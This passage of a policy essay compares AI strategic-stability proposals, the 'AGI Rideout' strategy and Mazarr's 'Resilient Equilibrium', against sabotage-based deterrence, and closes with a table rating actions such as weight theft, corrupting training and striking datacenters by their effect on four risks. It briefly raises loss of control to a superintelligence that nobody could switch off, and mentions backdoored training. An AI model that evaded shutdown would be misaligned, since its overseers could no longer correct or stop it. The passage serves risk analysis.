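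Two of the people who wrote the 2025 commentary have since helped to develop strategies that don't rely on sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to get the United States through the transition to AGI without a disaster, however the transition unfolds. It recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It draws on the developments that stabilized the superpowers' nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

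The strategy most directly addresses the risk of war. China would have less reason to attack American AI if the AI could survive, and the United States would have less reason to panic about a Chinese lead if it could counter China's new weapons. These defenses would also reduce the danger of a monopoly, but only for countries that can afford them, and only if they remain effective against a superintelligence.

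Rideout does much less about loss of control. Frelinger and Mueller explicitly don't try to restrict the pace of AI, and one of their aims is to avoid disrupting American progress. Governments might hurry less if they no longer feared falling behind, but nothing in the strategy would stop one that hurried anyway. A more resilient AI industry would also be harder for foreigners to interrupt if it were about to make a terrible mistake.

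Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible about AI programs in China and elsewhere, and would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The main element is resilience across all of society, including stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure, disaster recovery and work on alignment.

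Unlike Rideout, Mazarr's plan is designed largely around misuse and smaller accidents. He expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, so he worries less about one country suddenly dominating the world than about a growing series of separate harms, such as an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack on a power grid, or a model that causes damage on its own. A country that has prepared for disasters will suffer less from all of them, whoever built the AI. He also wants the two governments to coordinate on risks they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

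However, two parts of the plan conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as it can about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, each country would be trying to find out what the other was hiding, and neither could be confident that it was succeeding. Both would then have to rely more on their promises not to attack, and Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough on their own.

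Mazarr's argument also depends on his forecast. He acknowledges that attitudes could change if there turned out to be a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence. A successful recursion might be such a threshold, and METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled makes it harder to rule out. Resilience would help a country recover from an AI that crashed its banking system, but it would do little against a superintelligence that nobody could switch off, and Mazarr offers no way to stop another state from building one.

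The choice between these strategies and MAIM therefore depends partly on which danger seems most urgent. The table compares the main actions.

| Action | Monopoly of power | Loss of control | Misuse | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving projects open to state spies | Less likely, because rivals can see and disrupt a bid for dominance | Less likely if rivals recognize a recursion in time | More likely, because thieves may get in the same way | Less likely, because hacking can replace missiles |
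| Stealing weights | Less likely, if the thief has enough chips | Probably more likely, with two holders | More likely, with two places to leak from | Less likely if the gap closes |
| Corrupting training | Less likely, because the builder can't trust its AI | Delayed, but the AI may be less reliable | Slightly more likely if others find a backdoor | More likely if the victim retaliates |
| Hiding a project | More likely | More likely, with fewer outside checks | Little clear effect | More likely through mistaken attacks |
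| Hardening a project | More likely, because rivals can't easily stop it | Unclear: better containment, but less outside pressure | Less likely, because weights are safer | More severe if only missiles would work |
| Dispersing a project | More likely, because it is harder to disable | More likely, because it is harder to shut down | More likely, with more people and sites | Unclear: an attack is less tempting but needs more targets |
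| Striking datacenters | Delayed, if the strike hits the right site | Delayed, unless the builder cuts safety work | Little effect on published models, and less cooperation | Much more likely |
| Rideout | Less likely, if defenses keep up | Largely unaddressed | Largely unaddressed | Less likely |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Less likely, if AI advances gradually | Small accidents do less harm, but a permanent loss remains possible | Less harmful | Less likely, if the promises hold |
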